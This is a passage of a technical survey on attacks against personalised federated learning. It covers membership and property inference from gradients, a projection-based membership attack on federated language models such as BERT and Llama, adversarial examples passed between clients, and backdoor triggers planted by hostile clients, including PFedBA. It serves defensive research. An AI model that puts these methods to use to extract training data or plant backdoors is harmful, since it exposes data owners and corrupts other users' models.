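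The main tests generously assumed that the attacker already knew half of the training set, but the attack needs much less. Against an AlexNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the attack was 75.1% accurate with 25,000 known members and 73.2% accurate with 10,000. Guessing would score 50%, because the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. An attacker who knows no members can train "shadow" models on similar data, then train the attack classifier on those models, whose members it knows. This scored 70.5%. The attacker can also sort the records into two groups without any labels and treat the group with smaller gradients as the members, which scored 75.0%.

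Federated learning helps the attacker because the server sees each client's model repeatedly. The table gives attack accuracy in federations of four clients. Texas-100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase-100 contains shopping histories.

| Dataset and model | Passive server | Passive client | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% | 87.3% |
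| Texas-100, fully connected | 66.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| Purchase-100, fully connected | 72.4% | 65.8% | 82.5% |

To test whether a client holds a particular record, a malicious server changes the model to raise the loss on that record. If the client holds it, training sharply lowers the loss again, and the attacker looks for that drop. The server also stops mixing other clients' updates into the model it sends to the victim, so the victim's data leave a stronger trace.

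A passive server's attack on AlexNet was 57.4% accurate when the server watched training between epochs 5 and 25 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and 85.1% accurate when it watched between epochs 100 and 300. A hostile client's attack becomes less accurate as more participants join, because the client sees only averages. In a separate test, its accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

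### Why overfitting helps the attacker

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Nasr and colleagues compared this gap with the success of attacks on finished models:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack using predictions | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
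| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas-100, fully connected | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Purchase-100, fully connected | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

AlexNet overfits most and leaks most, but overfitting doesn't fully explain the leakage. ResNet and DenseNet have similar gaps between training and test accuracy (16 and 18 points), yet the gradient attack does ten points better on DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues point to DenseNet's size, 25.6 million parameters against ResNet's 1.7 million, which gives it more capacity to memorise individual images.

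Small training sets also encourage memorisation. In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) tested a method that groups clients with similar data and trains one model per group. When a minority made up 10% of 200 clients, a membership inference attack was 81% accurate on the minority's data and 51.5% accurate on the majority's. When the minority made up 30%, accuracy on its data fell to 63%.

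A withheld head trains only on one client's examples, so it will probably memorise them more than an averaged head would. This does no harm while the head stays private to the client, but a hospital that let outsiders query its finished personal model might expose more about its patients than it would with the common model.

A head doesn't have to leak membership, however. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models under encryption, the head is a single linear layer trained for 200 steps on thousands of examples per class. A strong membership attack did little better than guessing, even with access to the unencrypted head. A cruder test, which uses only whether the head classifies an example correctly, reached an AUC of 0.72 on one dataset. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *HE-OFT* attributes the 0.72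 to a confound, which the stronger attack avoids by calibrating separately for each example.

### Which layers reveal membership

Measurements on AlexNet by Nasr and colleagues suggest that withholding the head's gradient would lower the accuracy of membership inference by only half a percentage point if the attacker still had the gradient of the layer below. They expected later layers to leak more because early layers extract simple features, such as edges, that suit any image, while later layers have more capacity and respond to more specific patterns. Accuracy did rise with depth, but only slightly. It was 75.1% with the gradient of the last layer, and 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.6% with those of the three layers below it. Using all four together gave 75.15%.

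Mazzone and colleagues used the same attack on smaller, fully connected networks and found a much bigger difference:

| Dataset | Second-to-last layer | Last layer | Excess over 50% | Ratio of the excesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 55.12% | 90.10% | 5.12 and 40.10 points | 7.8 |
| MNIST | 50.81% | 64.49% | 0.81 and 14.49 points | 17.8 |

The paper's main claim, that encrypting one layer reduces membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, comes from its MNIST result. The factor is large because the attack on the second-to-last layer beat guessing by only 0.81 points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any difference. If that attack had scored one point higher, the factor would have been 8.0. The Purchase-100 result is more impressive in practice, despite its smaller factor, because hiding the last layer there prevents an attack that was right nine times out of ten.

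Mazzone and colleagues trained some models on small subsets of the data to make the models vulnerable. This may explain why their last-layer attack did much better than Nasr and colleagues' attack on a whole Purchase-100 network of the same design (73.4%). On MNIST, the last-layer attack rose clearly above chance only after 90 epochs, and many federations would stop training well before that.

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) reports results between these two. In its defense, phones hide some layers in a protected part of the processor that other software can't read. Hiding the last layer of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, lowered the attack's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding three more layers helped little. On a version of AlexNet with three fully connected layers, hiding all three lowered the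 AUC from 0.79 to 0.59. When only the first of the three was hidden, an attacker who used the other two reached an AUC of 0.56.

That last result affects which layers a client should withhold. A client that keeps only the final layer of such a network still sends the two large fully connected layers below it. Withholding all the fully connected layers would make more sense, but the client would then have to train many more parameters alone.

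These experiments may underestimate how much withholding the head protects clients. To calculate a record's gradient at a lower layer, the attacker has to run the record through the whole network and pass the error back from the output. A FedPer server does not have the client's head. It could train a substitute on public data, but the gradients would differ from those of the client's own network, and none of these studies measured how much accuracy the attack would lose.

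Some other attacks depend on the head more directly. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could tell that a person's data were in the training set using other samples from that person, without the training records. Their attack checks whether the model's loss on those samples is unusually low. On handwritten characters, it reached an F1 score of up to 0.8 (1 is perfect) when the attacker already knew the membership of only five people. The attack needs a complete model to make predictions, and under FedPer the server never has one.

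The server may also try to find out which client holds a record. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu et al., 2024) describes one method that picks the client whose model has the lowest loss on the record, and another that tracks changes in the last layer's biases. Neither would work as published against clients that withhold their heads. Bai and colleagues are less hopeful about sending a small selection of gradient entries from the whole model as a defense. In one two-client test, sending only 10% of the updates lowered a membership attack's AUC from 0.93 to 0.84.

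### Inferring attributes and properties

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes attributes from properties slightly differently from NIST. An attribute is one of the model's input features, while a property is not an input feature but correlates with some of them. If a model takes a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, an attacker who knows two of these attributes might infer the third. Whether the patient smokes would be a property.

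An attacker can use a membership attack to infer a missing attribute of a record by testing the record with each possible value and keeping the version most likely to be a member. To infer a property of a client's data, the attacker usually collects examples with and without the property, computes gradients on batches of each using the current global model, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the client's update.

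Membership inference works best on models that overfit, but property inference can also work on models that generalise well. A model that learns to recognise smiles may respond differently to men's and women's faces, and its gradients will differ accordingly, even if it hasn't memorised any faces.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is usually a minor privacy risk because it reveals something about a whole dataset, not a particular person. The paper makes an exception for federated clients whose data come from one or a few people. Most phones fit this exception. If the server infers from a phone's update that its data come mostly from a woman, it has learned something about the phone's owner. A hospital's update might reveal only that most of its patients are women.

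### Do some layers reveal more about properties?

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, tried to predict which layers leak properties. One of their measures compares how well an attack classifier predicts the property $p$ with and without a layer's gradient $g_l$:

$$\hat{I} = \min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log f[\varnothing](p_i) \;-\; \min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log f[g_{l,i}](p_i)$$

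The classifier $f$ comes from a chosen family, such as random forests, and assigns a probability to the true value of the property in each of $n$ examples. If half the examples have the property, the best prediction without the gradient is always 0.5, and the first term is 0.69. If the gradient lets the classifier assign the true value a probability of 0.9, the second term is 0.11 and the layer's score is about 0.59. A second measure, which doesn't depend on the type of attack, is how strongly a layer's gradient responds to changes in the model's output.

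Mo and colleagues compared three networks on three sets of face photographs. Both measures, and the success of actual attacks, indicated that the most revealing layer was the first fully connected one, which in VGG-11 comes straight after the last convolution. The same was true when the attack targeted age, gender or hair in a model being trained to detect glasses.

Mazzone and colleagues found no such order. They trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers to recognise gender in face photographs, then tried to infer whether the people in a batch were black. The table shows the attack's accuracy for each layer in four separate training runs, where random guessing would score 50%.

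| Layer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 66.9% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Convolution 2 | 81.4% | 74.3% | 69.6% | 93.4% | 79.7% |
| Convolution 3 | 88.1% | 72.0% | 79.1% | 91.8% | 82.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 95.1% | 53.2% | 66.3% | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fully connected 2 | 81.7% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 96.0% | 72.4% |

The first fully connected layer leaked most in two runs and least in another, where it was almost useless to the attacker. The third convolutional layer had the highest average over the four runs, at 82.7%. On a second task, recognising handwritten letters, the attack couldn't tell upper case from lower case with any layer or combination of layers.

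The two studies may both be right, since Mo and colleagues ran each trial 20 times, enough to reveal a tendency that four runs would miss. But a client trains its model once, and the tendency doesn't protect it if the convolutional layers it shares happen to be the revealing ones. In all four of Mazzone and colleagues' runs, at least one convolutional layer gave the attacker an accuracy of 74% or more, so withholding the fully connected layers would have left that information in the update.

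Ait Messaoud and colleagues found similar results. Their property attack on LeNet-5 had an AUC of 0.99, and hiding any single layer didn't lower it. Hiding the last three layers lowered it to 0.95, and hiding four of the five lowered it to 0.85. Hiding two layers at a time and changing them between rounds worked better, lowering the AUC to 0.78. However, their attacker replaced the missing values with averages, and one who trained a separate classifier for each pattern of missing layers might do better.

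Withholding the head hides the last layer's gradient, the obvious source for inferring a client's mix of labels. *FRIDA* (2024) uses two published attacks that estimate the mix from this gradient. But if the server knows the head's weights, Zhang and Chow's label attack on the layer below the head remains possible.

### A direct test of withheld layers

Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021) tested FedPer in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*. Their clients were people carrying phones that recorded movement, and the model had to recognise six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. They used two datasets, MotionSense, which covers 24 people, and MobiAct, which covers 58. The clients shared the network's two convolutional layers and withheld the fully connected layers above them.

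Withholding the upper layers improved the model's accuracy by an average of 1% on MotionSense and 7% on MobiAct. It also sped up training. On MotionSense, FedPer reached 90% accuracy after 12 rounds, while FedAvg took 100.

To infer gender, the attacking server does more than observe:

1. All the clients train on 80% of their data and send their updates.
2. The server averages only the women's models and sends the result to everyone.
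3. The clients train this model on their remaining data and send new updates.
4. The server trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on some clients' updates and uses it to predict the gender of the others.

Starting every client from a women's model should make men's updates stand out, because men's data fit that model less well. The server used the same method to infer who was overweight. It counts as malicious here because it departs from the protocol, although it only chooses which updates to average and doesn't tamper with individual parameters.

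Against FedAvg, the server identified gender correctly about 90% of the time on MotionSense. FedPer lowered the accuracy of the two attribute attacks by 10% to 20%, depending on the dataset and the attribute. On MotionSense, the server could therefore still identify gender correctly at least 70% of the time, far better than chance. As in the face experiments, the convolutional layers carried a good deal of information about the user.

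FedPer lowered the accuracy of membership inference more, by 15% on average. On MotionSense, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In this attack, the server tried to tell which people had taken part in an earlier round of training, not whether a particular recording was in the data.

Jourdan and colleagues also compared FedPer with FedAvg clients that add random noise to their updates. The noise lowered activity accuracy by 10% on MotionSense and 6% on MobiAct, and FedPer still protected better against both kinds of attack. This is weak evidence that withholding layers works better than adding noise, because they tried only one level of noise, from a normal distribution written as $N(0, 0.01)$. They also stated no privacy budget, so the intended privacy guarantee is unknown. Less noise might have protected nearly as well and reduced accuracy less.

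The small number of people is a bigger problem. With 24 users, each person accounts for about four percentage points of attack accuracy, so a 10-point drop means that the server was wrong about two or three more people. An attacker guessing at random on 24 people would score between about 30% and 70% in most experiments. Jourdan and colleagues repeated their cross-validation ten times, which averages out the effect of how the data was split but doesn't add people. The result on MobiAct, which has 58 users, is more reliable but still rough.

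They also tested only one task and one small network, and did not try a reconstruction attack. Even so, the results fit the single-layer experiments, in that withholding the upper layers hampers membership inference more than it hampers property inference.

### Newer tests and a stronger attack

A more recent test on images also found little leakage from shared lower layers. In *CRIP* (2026), a personalised method that needs only one round of communication, clients share a feature extractor. The attacker trains a shadow extractor from the same public starting point, a pretrained ResNet-18, then trains a classifier to recognise members from the shadow's features and applies it to the client's extractor. The paper notes that finding no substantial leakage here does not guarantee protection against other attacks. The attack was mild because it used only features, which Nasr and colleagues had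 found less revealing than gradients, and had access to the client's extractor only once, whereas a FedPer server would receive it in every round the client joins.

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ProjRes, a much stronger attack against language models that needs no attack classifier or overfitting. Like *DAGER*, it tests whether a vector lies in the subspace that a layer's gradient spans.

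The server takes a text that it suspects a client used and runs it through the layers below an adapter to get the vector that would enter the adapter. It then finds the closest point in the subspace and adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates of the two. If the total is below a small threshold, typically 0.01, the server concludes that the text was in the batch. In the three-number example used earlier for *DAGER*, the total is 0 for each of the client's own tokens and 2 for the token $(1, 1, 0)$.

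The table gives the AUC for clients that train adapters on batches of 16 texts. The best of seven earlier attacks never exceeded 0.75 in these settings.

| Model | CoLA | SST-5 | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

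As with *DAGER*, the attack weakens when a batch contains many tokens. IMDB's film reviews are long enough to weaken it even in small batches. On SST-5's short sentences, the attack on Qwen2.5 was perfect for batches of up to 64 sentences. At 1,024 sentences, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.96, depending on which module the client trained.

Deng and colleagues placed a single adapter at each of BERT's 12 layers in turn, and the AUC of ProjRes was 1.0 every time. It was also 1.0 after one epoch of training and after 400. The finding that later layers leak more, and that leakage grows with training, applies to attacks that detect memorisation. ProjRes reads the batch directly from the gradient, so neither factor affects it.

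Withholding the head does not stop ProjRes, which uses nothing above the adapter. Withholding trained layers below the adapter would help, because the server couldn't calculate the right vector for its candidate text. But clients that train adapters usually freeze those layers at public values, so the server can still calculate it. The attack requires the exact text and has been evaluated only on FedSGD. *DAGER*, which uses a similar test, still worked after 40 local steps, so local training may not hinder ProjRes much.

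In Deng and colleagues' experiments, their attack withstood weak differential privacy noise but not strong noise, although they describe it as effective even under strong differential privacy. With noise of 0.01, the AUC for batches of four was still 0.996, and BERT's accuracy on CoLA fell from 91% to 84%. With noise of 0.1, the AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.58, close to guessing, but accuracy fell to 51%, which made the model useless. According to *FISGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, breaking the link between inputs and gradients without this loss of accuracy is an open problem.

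Sending only the largest gradient entries lowers the model's accuracy less but protects less reliably. When clients sent 0.1% of the entries, accuracy was 81%. The attack's AUC was 0.51 for batches of 16, but 0.78 for batches of two.

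## Adversarial examples and backdoors from other clients

The attacks described so far extract information about clients' data. A hostile client can also use adversarial examples or backdoors to make other clients' models give wrong answers.

Sharing a model makes both adversarial examples and backdoor attacks easier. In FedAvg, every client has nearly the same parameters, so a hostile client can first test an attack on its own copy. A member of a federated spam filter could reword a message until its own filter lets it through, then send it to the other members. Nobody can detect this during training, because the attacker follows the protocol and does the rest on its own device. The server could attack even more easily, since it can work out each client's exact model from the update it receives.

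A withheld layer denies both attackers part of the victim's model. How much that helps depends on whether the attack needs that part.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

To craft an adversarial example, the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input, much as in gradient inversion. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y))\big)$$

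Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is how fast the loss rises with each pixel, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The operation $\Pi$ pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original, so that a person wouldn't notice the change.

Suppose a simple model tells 3s from 8s by a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker raises each pixel by 0.05 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.05 where the weight is negative. Each change is only a twentieth of the range from black to white, but together they shift the sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9. If another client's weights are the same size but have the opposite sign for 30% of the pixels, the same altered image shifts that client's sum by 40% as much, or 1.6. That may still be enough to make the client's model classify a 3 as an 8, in which case the adversarial example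 is said to transfer.

### Attacks between clients

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured how well adversarial examples transfer among 40 clients with different data. Each client crafted examples on its own model and used them against all the others. For comparison, an outside attacker crafted examples on a separately trained model.

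The experiments covered FedAvg, FedEM (a personalised method), and clients that trained alone. They also covered adversarial training, in which clients add correctly labelled adversarial examples to their training data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity photographs sorted into 16 classes. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked by a client | CIFAR-10, attacked by an outsider | Celebrities, clean | Celebrities, attacked by a client |
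|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% | 78% | 0% |
| Training alone | 38% | 33% | 38% | 61% | 37% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% | 81% | 13% |
| FedAvg, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% | 78% | 18% |
| Training alone, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| FedEM, adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% | 78% | 35% |

Adversarial training protected FedAvg well against outside attackers but poorly against other clients, who can craft new examples using the adversarially trained model. Clients that trained alone lost little accuracy under attack, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already low without one.

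Kim and colleagues report that combining adversarial training with personalisation makes models at least 60% more robust to attacks by other clients. The 60% figure matches their CIFAR-10 result, where accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 48% while clean accuracy fell from 80% to 66%. If attacks were mixed at random with ordinary images, the personalised method would classify more images correctly overall only when attacks made up more than 44% of the inputs. A real attacker chooses the inputs that matter most, so the method may be worthwhile even when attacks are less frequent. On the celebrity photographs, robustness nearly doubled with no loss of clean accuracy.

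This result is weak evidence about withheld layers, because FedEM doesn't withhold any. All clients jointly train three complete models, and each client combines them using its own mixing weights. A hostile client therefore has all three models and lacks only the victim's mixing weights. Several hostile clients did more damage to plain FedEM when they averaged their changes to an image, though adversarial training largely prevented this.

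The experiments do support the general idea that clients are harder to attack when their models differ. Kim and colleagues measured how far an image has to move in a given direction before each of two models changes its prediction. In the directions that attackers use, the average difference between the two distances was 0 for FedAvg, 4.5 for FedEM and 24 for clients that trained alone. Letting FedAvg clients continue training on their own data also made them more robust, but their clean accuracy eventually fell.

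A FedPer client's personal head may not protect it much. A hostile client has the shared feature extractor, so it could look for a small change to an image that moves its features towards those of another class. The victim's head would then receive the wrong features, and the attacker wouldn't need to know the head's weights. With LG-FedAvg, the attacker would have to rely on its own lower layers, and the changes it finds might have less effect on the victim's. Kim and colleagues tested neither method.

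### How similar do the models have to be?

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied this question for FedProx, a version of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the common model. Their argument starts from the fact that the attacker and the victim begin each round with the same parameters. After $m$ local steps, the distance between their models $w_A$ and $w_V$ is at most

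$$\eta\, G \sum_{c} \big|p_A(c) - p_V(c)\big| \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}$$

where $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the two clients' data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the size of the largest gradient. The constant $b$ describes how quickly a small difference between the models grows. If the models are close, an adversarial example that raises the loss on one has to raise it on the other by a similar amount.

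The bound guarantees that adversarial examples transfer between clients with similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that clients with different data are safe. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, transfer weakened as the clients' classes diverged, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5, but not enough to protect the clients. When attackers changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, accuracy fell below 1% on both datasets, even when the data was divided unevenly.

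Adversarial training helped on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images. Xiong and colleagues added a module that splits each image into components and learns how much of each to keep.

| Defence | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, attacked | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | Below 1% | 75.6% | Below 1% |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 47.5% | 74.5% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial training and the module | 83.6% | 52.6% | 77.5% | 56.7% |

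The bound depends on the common starting point, so it doesn't apply to withheld layers, which are never reset to common values. Two clients' heads may start far apart and stay that way, so transfer between them isn't guaranteed. But attacks between clients with different data nearly always succeed, which suggests that moderate differences in the parameters are not enough to prevent transfer.

### Attacking without a copy of the model

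An attacker may not need the shared model to craft adversarial examples. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, considered hostile clients who behave normally throughout training, then pool their own data, train a substitute model on it and craft adversarial examples on the substitute. Li, Gao and Wang chose this setting because people who use a federated app often can't read the model inside it.

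They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and trained a ResNet-50. To measure transfer, they selected images that the substitute and federated models both classified correctly, then altered them to fool the substitute. The transfer rate was the share of images fooling the substitute that also fooled the federated model. With ordinary training, data from one or two clients gave a rate of only about 3%. Pretraining and varied copies of the images raised this to 36% for one client and 48% for two. With a stronger method of crafting the examples, data from three clients gave a rate above 80%. A substitute trained on CIFAR-100, which contains different classes, did poorly.

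Withholding layers can't stop this attack, because it uses nothing that the clients share. Withholding them may still make the attack harder, since Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less well when clients' data were more uneven and when more clients took part in each round. But those tests targeted a common model averaged across all the clients, and a personal model might resemble the attackers' substitute more or less closely than the common model does.

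Federated training itself also makes a model somewhat more resistant to adversarial examples from centrally trained models. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with federated learning and another centrally, stopping each at 90% clean accuracy. Adversarial examples from a centrally trained model fooled the federated model 72% of the time and another centrally trained model 91% of the time. But examples from a federated model fooled a federated target 99.8% of the time. Hostile clients can train such a model by running federated averaging among themselves, so this resistance is not a dependable defence.

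### Hiding layers from the client

Another approach is to hide layers from the clients instead of the server. Running the first layer in the protected part of a phone's processor, which Ait Messaoud and colleagues used against privacy attacks, could also hamper adversarial examples. An attacker needs that layer's weights to compute how the loss changes with each pixel, for the same reason as in Mazzone and colleagues' argument about reconstruction. Unlike a withheld layer, a layer in protected hardware can still be averaged across clients, so no client has to train it alone and clean accuracy need not fall.

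An attacker can get around this in two ways. If the device shows the model's output probabilities, the attacker can change one pixel at a time and see how they change. For the digit classifier, that takes 784 extra runs for each step of the attack. Online services can charge for such queries or block suspicious users, but a client can query its own device as often as it likes. The attacker can also train a substitute model, as Li and colleagues' hostile clients did. An adversarial example found either way should work on every device that runs the same model, whereas withheld layers would at least differ between victims.

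### Backdoors and partial sharing

A hostile client plants a backdoor during training by adding a trigger to some of its images, giving them all the label it wants the model to predict, and training on them as usual. Averaging its update with the others passes the link between trigger and label to every client. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, which makes the attack hard to notice.

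Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested whether personalisation blocks this spread. They ran 600 experiments with four attacks and six personalised methods, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten characters from FEMNIST. The attacks used these triggers:

- a small grid pattern in the corner of the image
- a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image
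- a faint wave pattern
- unusual images with the wrong label, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks.

The attacker was a single client out of 100 or 200 that joined every tenth round and could change only its own data. For the first three triggers, it poisoned half of its images, which on CIFAR-10 came to about 0.55% of all training images. At that level, the blended-picture trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time against some methods.

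Two of the six methods share only part of the model. FedRep, which withholds the head, kept the attack success rate below 20% for the blended-picture trigger and below 10% for the other triggers. A ten-class model gives some images the target label by chance, so a rate below 10% is close to having no backdoor. FedBN, which withholds the batch normalisation layers, kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% on an 18-layer ResNet.

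The other four methods, including FedEM and ordinary fine-tuning after FedAvg, share the whole model and gave little or no protection. One of them, pFedMe, looked safer at first, but the attack's success rate rose by 15 percentage points when clients trained for six local passes instead of three.

The attacks left clean accuracy almost unchanged under every method, so partial sharing compared well with standard defences at the server. On FedAvg, limiting the size of updates, adding noise, and keeping only the most typical update each reduced backdoor success but also seriously reduced clean accuracy. Averaging several typical updates preserved clean accuracy but did not stop the backdoor.

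### Why a private head helps

The shared feature extractor in FedRep learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned images, most of the features formed a single cluster. The victims' heads protected them because those heads had never trained on an image that linked these features to the target label.

The formula for a layer's gradient may explain why. The gradient of a weight in the head is the rate for the weight's output multiplied by its input feature. Suppose one feature is 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On a clean image, every weight attached to that feature has zero gradient, so training on clean data never changes those weights. In FedAvg, the attacker's updates may have raised the weight from this feature to the target label to 3, which adds 15 to the target's output whenever the trigger appears. In a private head, that weight keeps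 its small random starting value, say 0.02, so the trigger adds only 0.1.

The same reasoning explains why fine-tuning a poisoned head on clean data doesn't remove the backdoor. Qin and colleagues tested this after FedAvg training, using the blended picture as the trigger. They compared the original model with two others. In one, each client trained the head further on its own data. In the other, each client reset the head to random values and trained it from scratch.

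| Head | ResNet-18, backdoor success | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | Small network, backdoor success | Small network, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| Trained further | 97.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| Reset and retrained | 47.2% | 81.1% | 13.8% | 76.1% |

A client that resets its head after training gets much of the protection without withholding any layers from the server, and gains a little clean accuracy. But the backdoor still succeeded nearly half the time on the larger network. The trigger's features probably overlap with those of ordinary images of the target class, so a new head that learns to recognise the class also responds to the trigger.

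FedBN protects clients in a different way, by letting each one rescale the features for itself, so the units that respond to the trigger on the attacker's model may not respond on the victim's. This works only if the clients' data differ. When Qin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly, FedBN gave no protection on the ResNet. The trained scale and shift values mattered more than the running averages. Withholding only the averages raised the attack's success rate to 90% on the ResNet, while withholding only the scales and shifts protected better than FedBN itself, with some loss of clean accuracy.

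### A trigger that survives personalisation

Qin and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could get past a private head. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, built one called PFedBA. Earlier attackers mostly chose a trigger in advance and trained the model to respond to it. PFedBA also adjusts the trigger to suit the model:

1. The hostile clients pool their data and look for a pattern that the current model already tends to assign to the target label.
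2. They adjust the pattern until the gradient on triggered images, labelled with the target, is as close as possible to the gradient on the same images without the trigger and with their true labels.
3. They add the pattern to part of their training data, train as usual and send their updates.
4. In later rounds, they repeat the second and third steps with the latest model.

Like Zhu and colleagues' reconstruction attack, the second step searches for an input that produces a given gradient. Here the attacker wants the backdoor task and the clean task to push the parameters in the same direction, so that training on clean data strengthens the backdoor instead of erasing it.

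In the tests, 10 of 100 clients were hostile and controlled both their data and their own training. The next table gives clean accuracy, then backdoor success. Fine-tuned FedAvg shares every layer, and FedRep withholds the head.

| Attack | Fine-tuned FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | FedRep, CIFAR-10 | FedRep, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% / 6.6% | 92.2% / 7.2% | 89.7% / 10.2% |
| Poisoned data from several clients | 89.4% / 43.7% | 92.1% / 59.8% | 90.0% / 29.1% |
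| Enlarged updates | 84.4% / 44.4% | 92.1% / 11.3% | 89.8% / 10.3% |
| Updates kept close to the common model | 90.0% / 44.5% | 92.0% / 51.3% | 89.9% / 17.8% |
| Changes to rarely used parameters | 90.1% / 47.3% | 92.2% / 55.9% | 90.0% / 16.5% |
| Slightly adjusted trigger | 90.1% / 64.3% | 92.4% / 73.7% | 90.6% / 37.9% |
| PFedBA | 90.0% / 98.7% | 92.3% / 99.4% | 89.9% / 93.3% |

PFedBA almost completely overcame the protection of the private head without changing clean accuracy. Adding defences at the server didn't help much. With four different defences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the attack still succeeded against FedRep 87% to 92% of the time.

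Four of the five older attacks succeeded more than half the time against FedRep on CIFAR-10, and did better against it than against fine-tuned FedAvg. This contradicts Qin and colleagues' finding that FedRep is robust to simple attacks. Lyu and colleagues used ten times as many hostile clients as Qin and colleagues, and an 8-by-8-pixel trigger in the centre of the image rather than a 3-by-3 grid in the corner. On Fashion-MNIST, FedRep withstood the older attacks fairly well. A private head therefore protects against a weak attacker, but less so as the attacker gains more clients or a better trigger.

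PFedBA probably works because it finds a trigger whose features already resemble those of the target class. A victim's head must recognise that class to classify correctly, so it responds to the trigger without having been trained on it. The trigger is thus similar to an adversarial example that works on any image, and the victim's private weights offer little protection against it.

The FedBN results are harder to use because they match those of fine-tuned FedAvg to the last decimal in five of the seven CIFAR-10 tests and six of the seven CIFAR-100 tests. Two different training methods would rarely agree so exactly. The network may have had no batch normalisation layers to withhold, in which case these tests provide no evidence about FedBN.

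### A private head against a hostile majority

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed withholding the head specifically as a defence against backdoors. Many server defences look for updates that differ from the rest, which fails when most clients are hostile. Withholding the head doesn't depend on an honest majority, because attackers never contribute to a client's private head.

A small experiment motivated the design of FL-PLAS, which trains and shares layers in the same way as FedPer. Zhang and colleagues trained one clean and one poisoned digit classifier, then swapped their heads and feature extractors. The trigger succeeded every time with the poisoned head and 10% of the time with the clean head, whichever feature extractor they used.

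Zhang and colleagues split the data unevenly among 100 clients and made as many as 90% of them malicious. The table shows the results at 90%.

| Test | Clean accuracy without an attack | FedAvg, backdoor success | FedAvg, clean accuracy | FL-PLAS, backdoor success | FL-PLAS, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added mark | 97% | 100% | 97% | 10% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, added mark | 79% | 35% | 65% | 5% | 76% |
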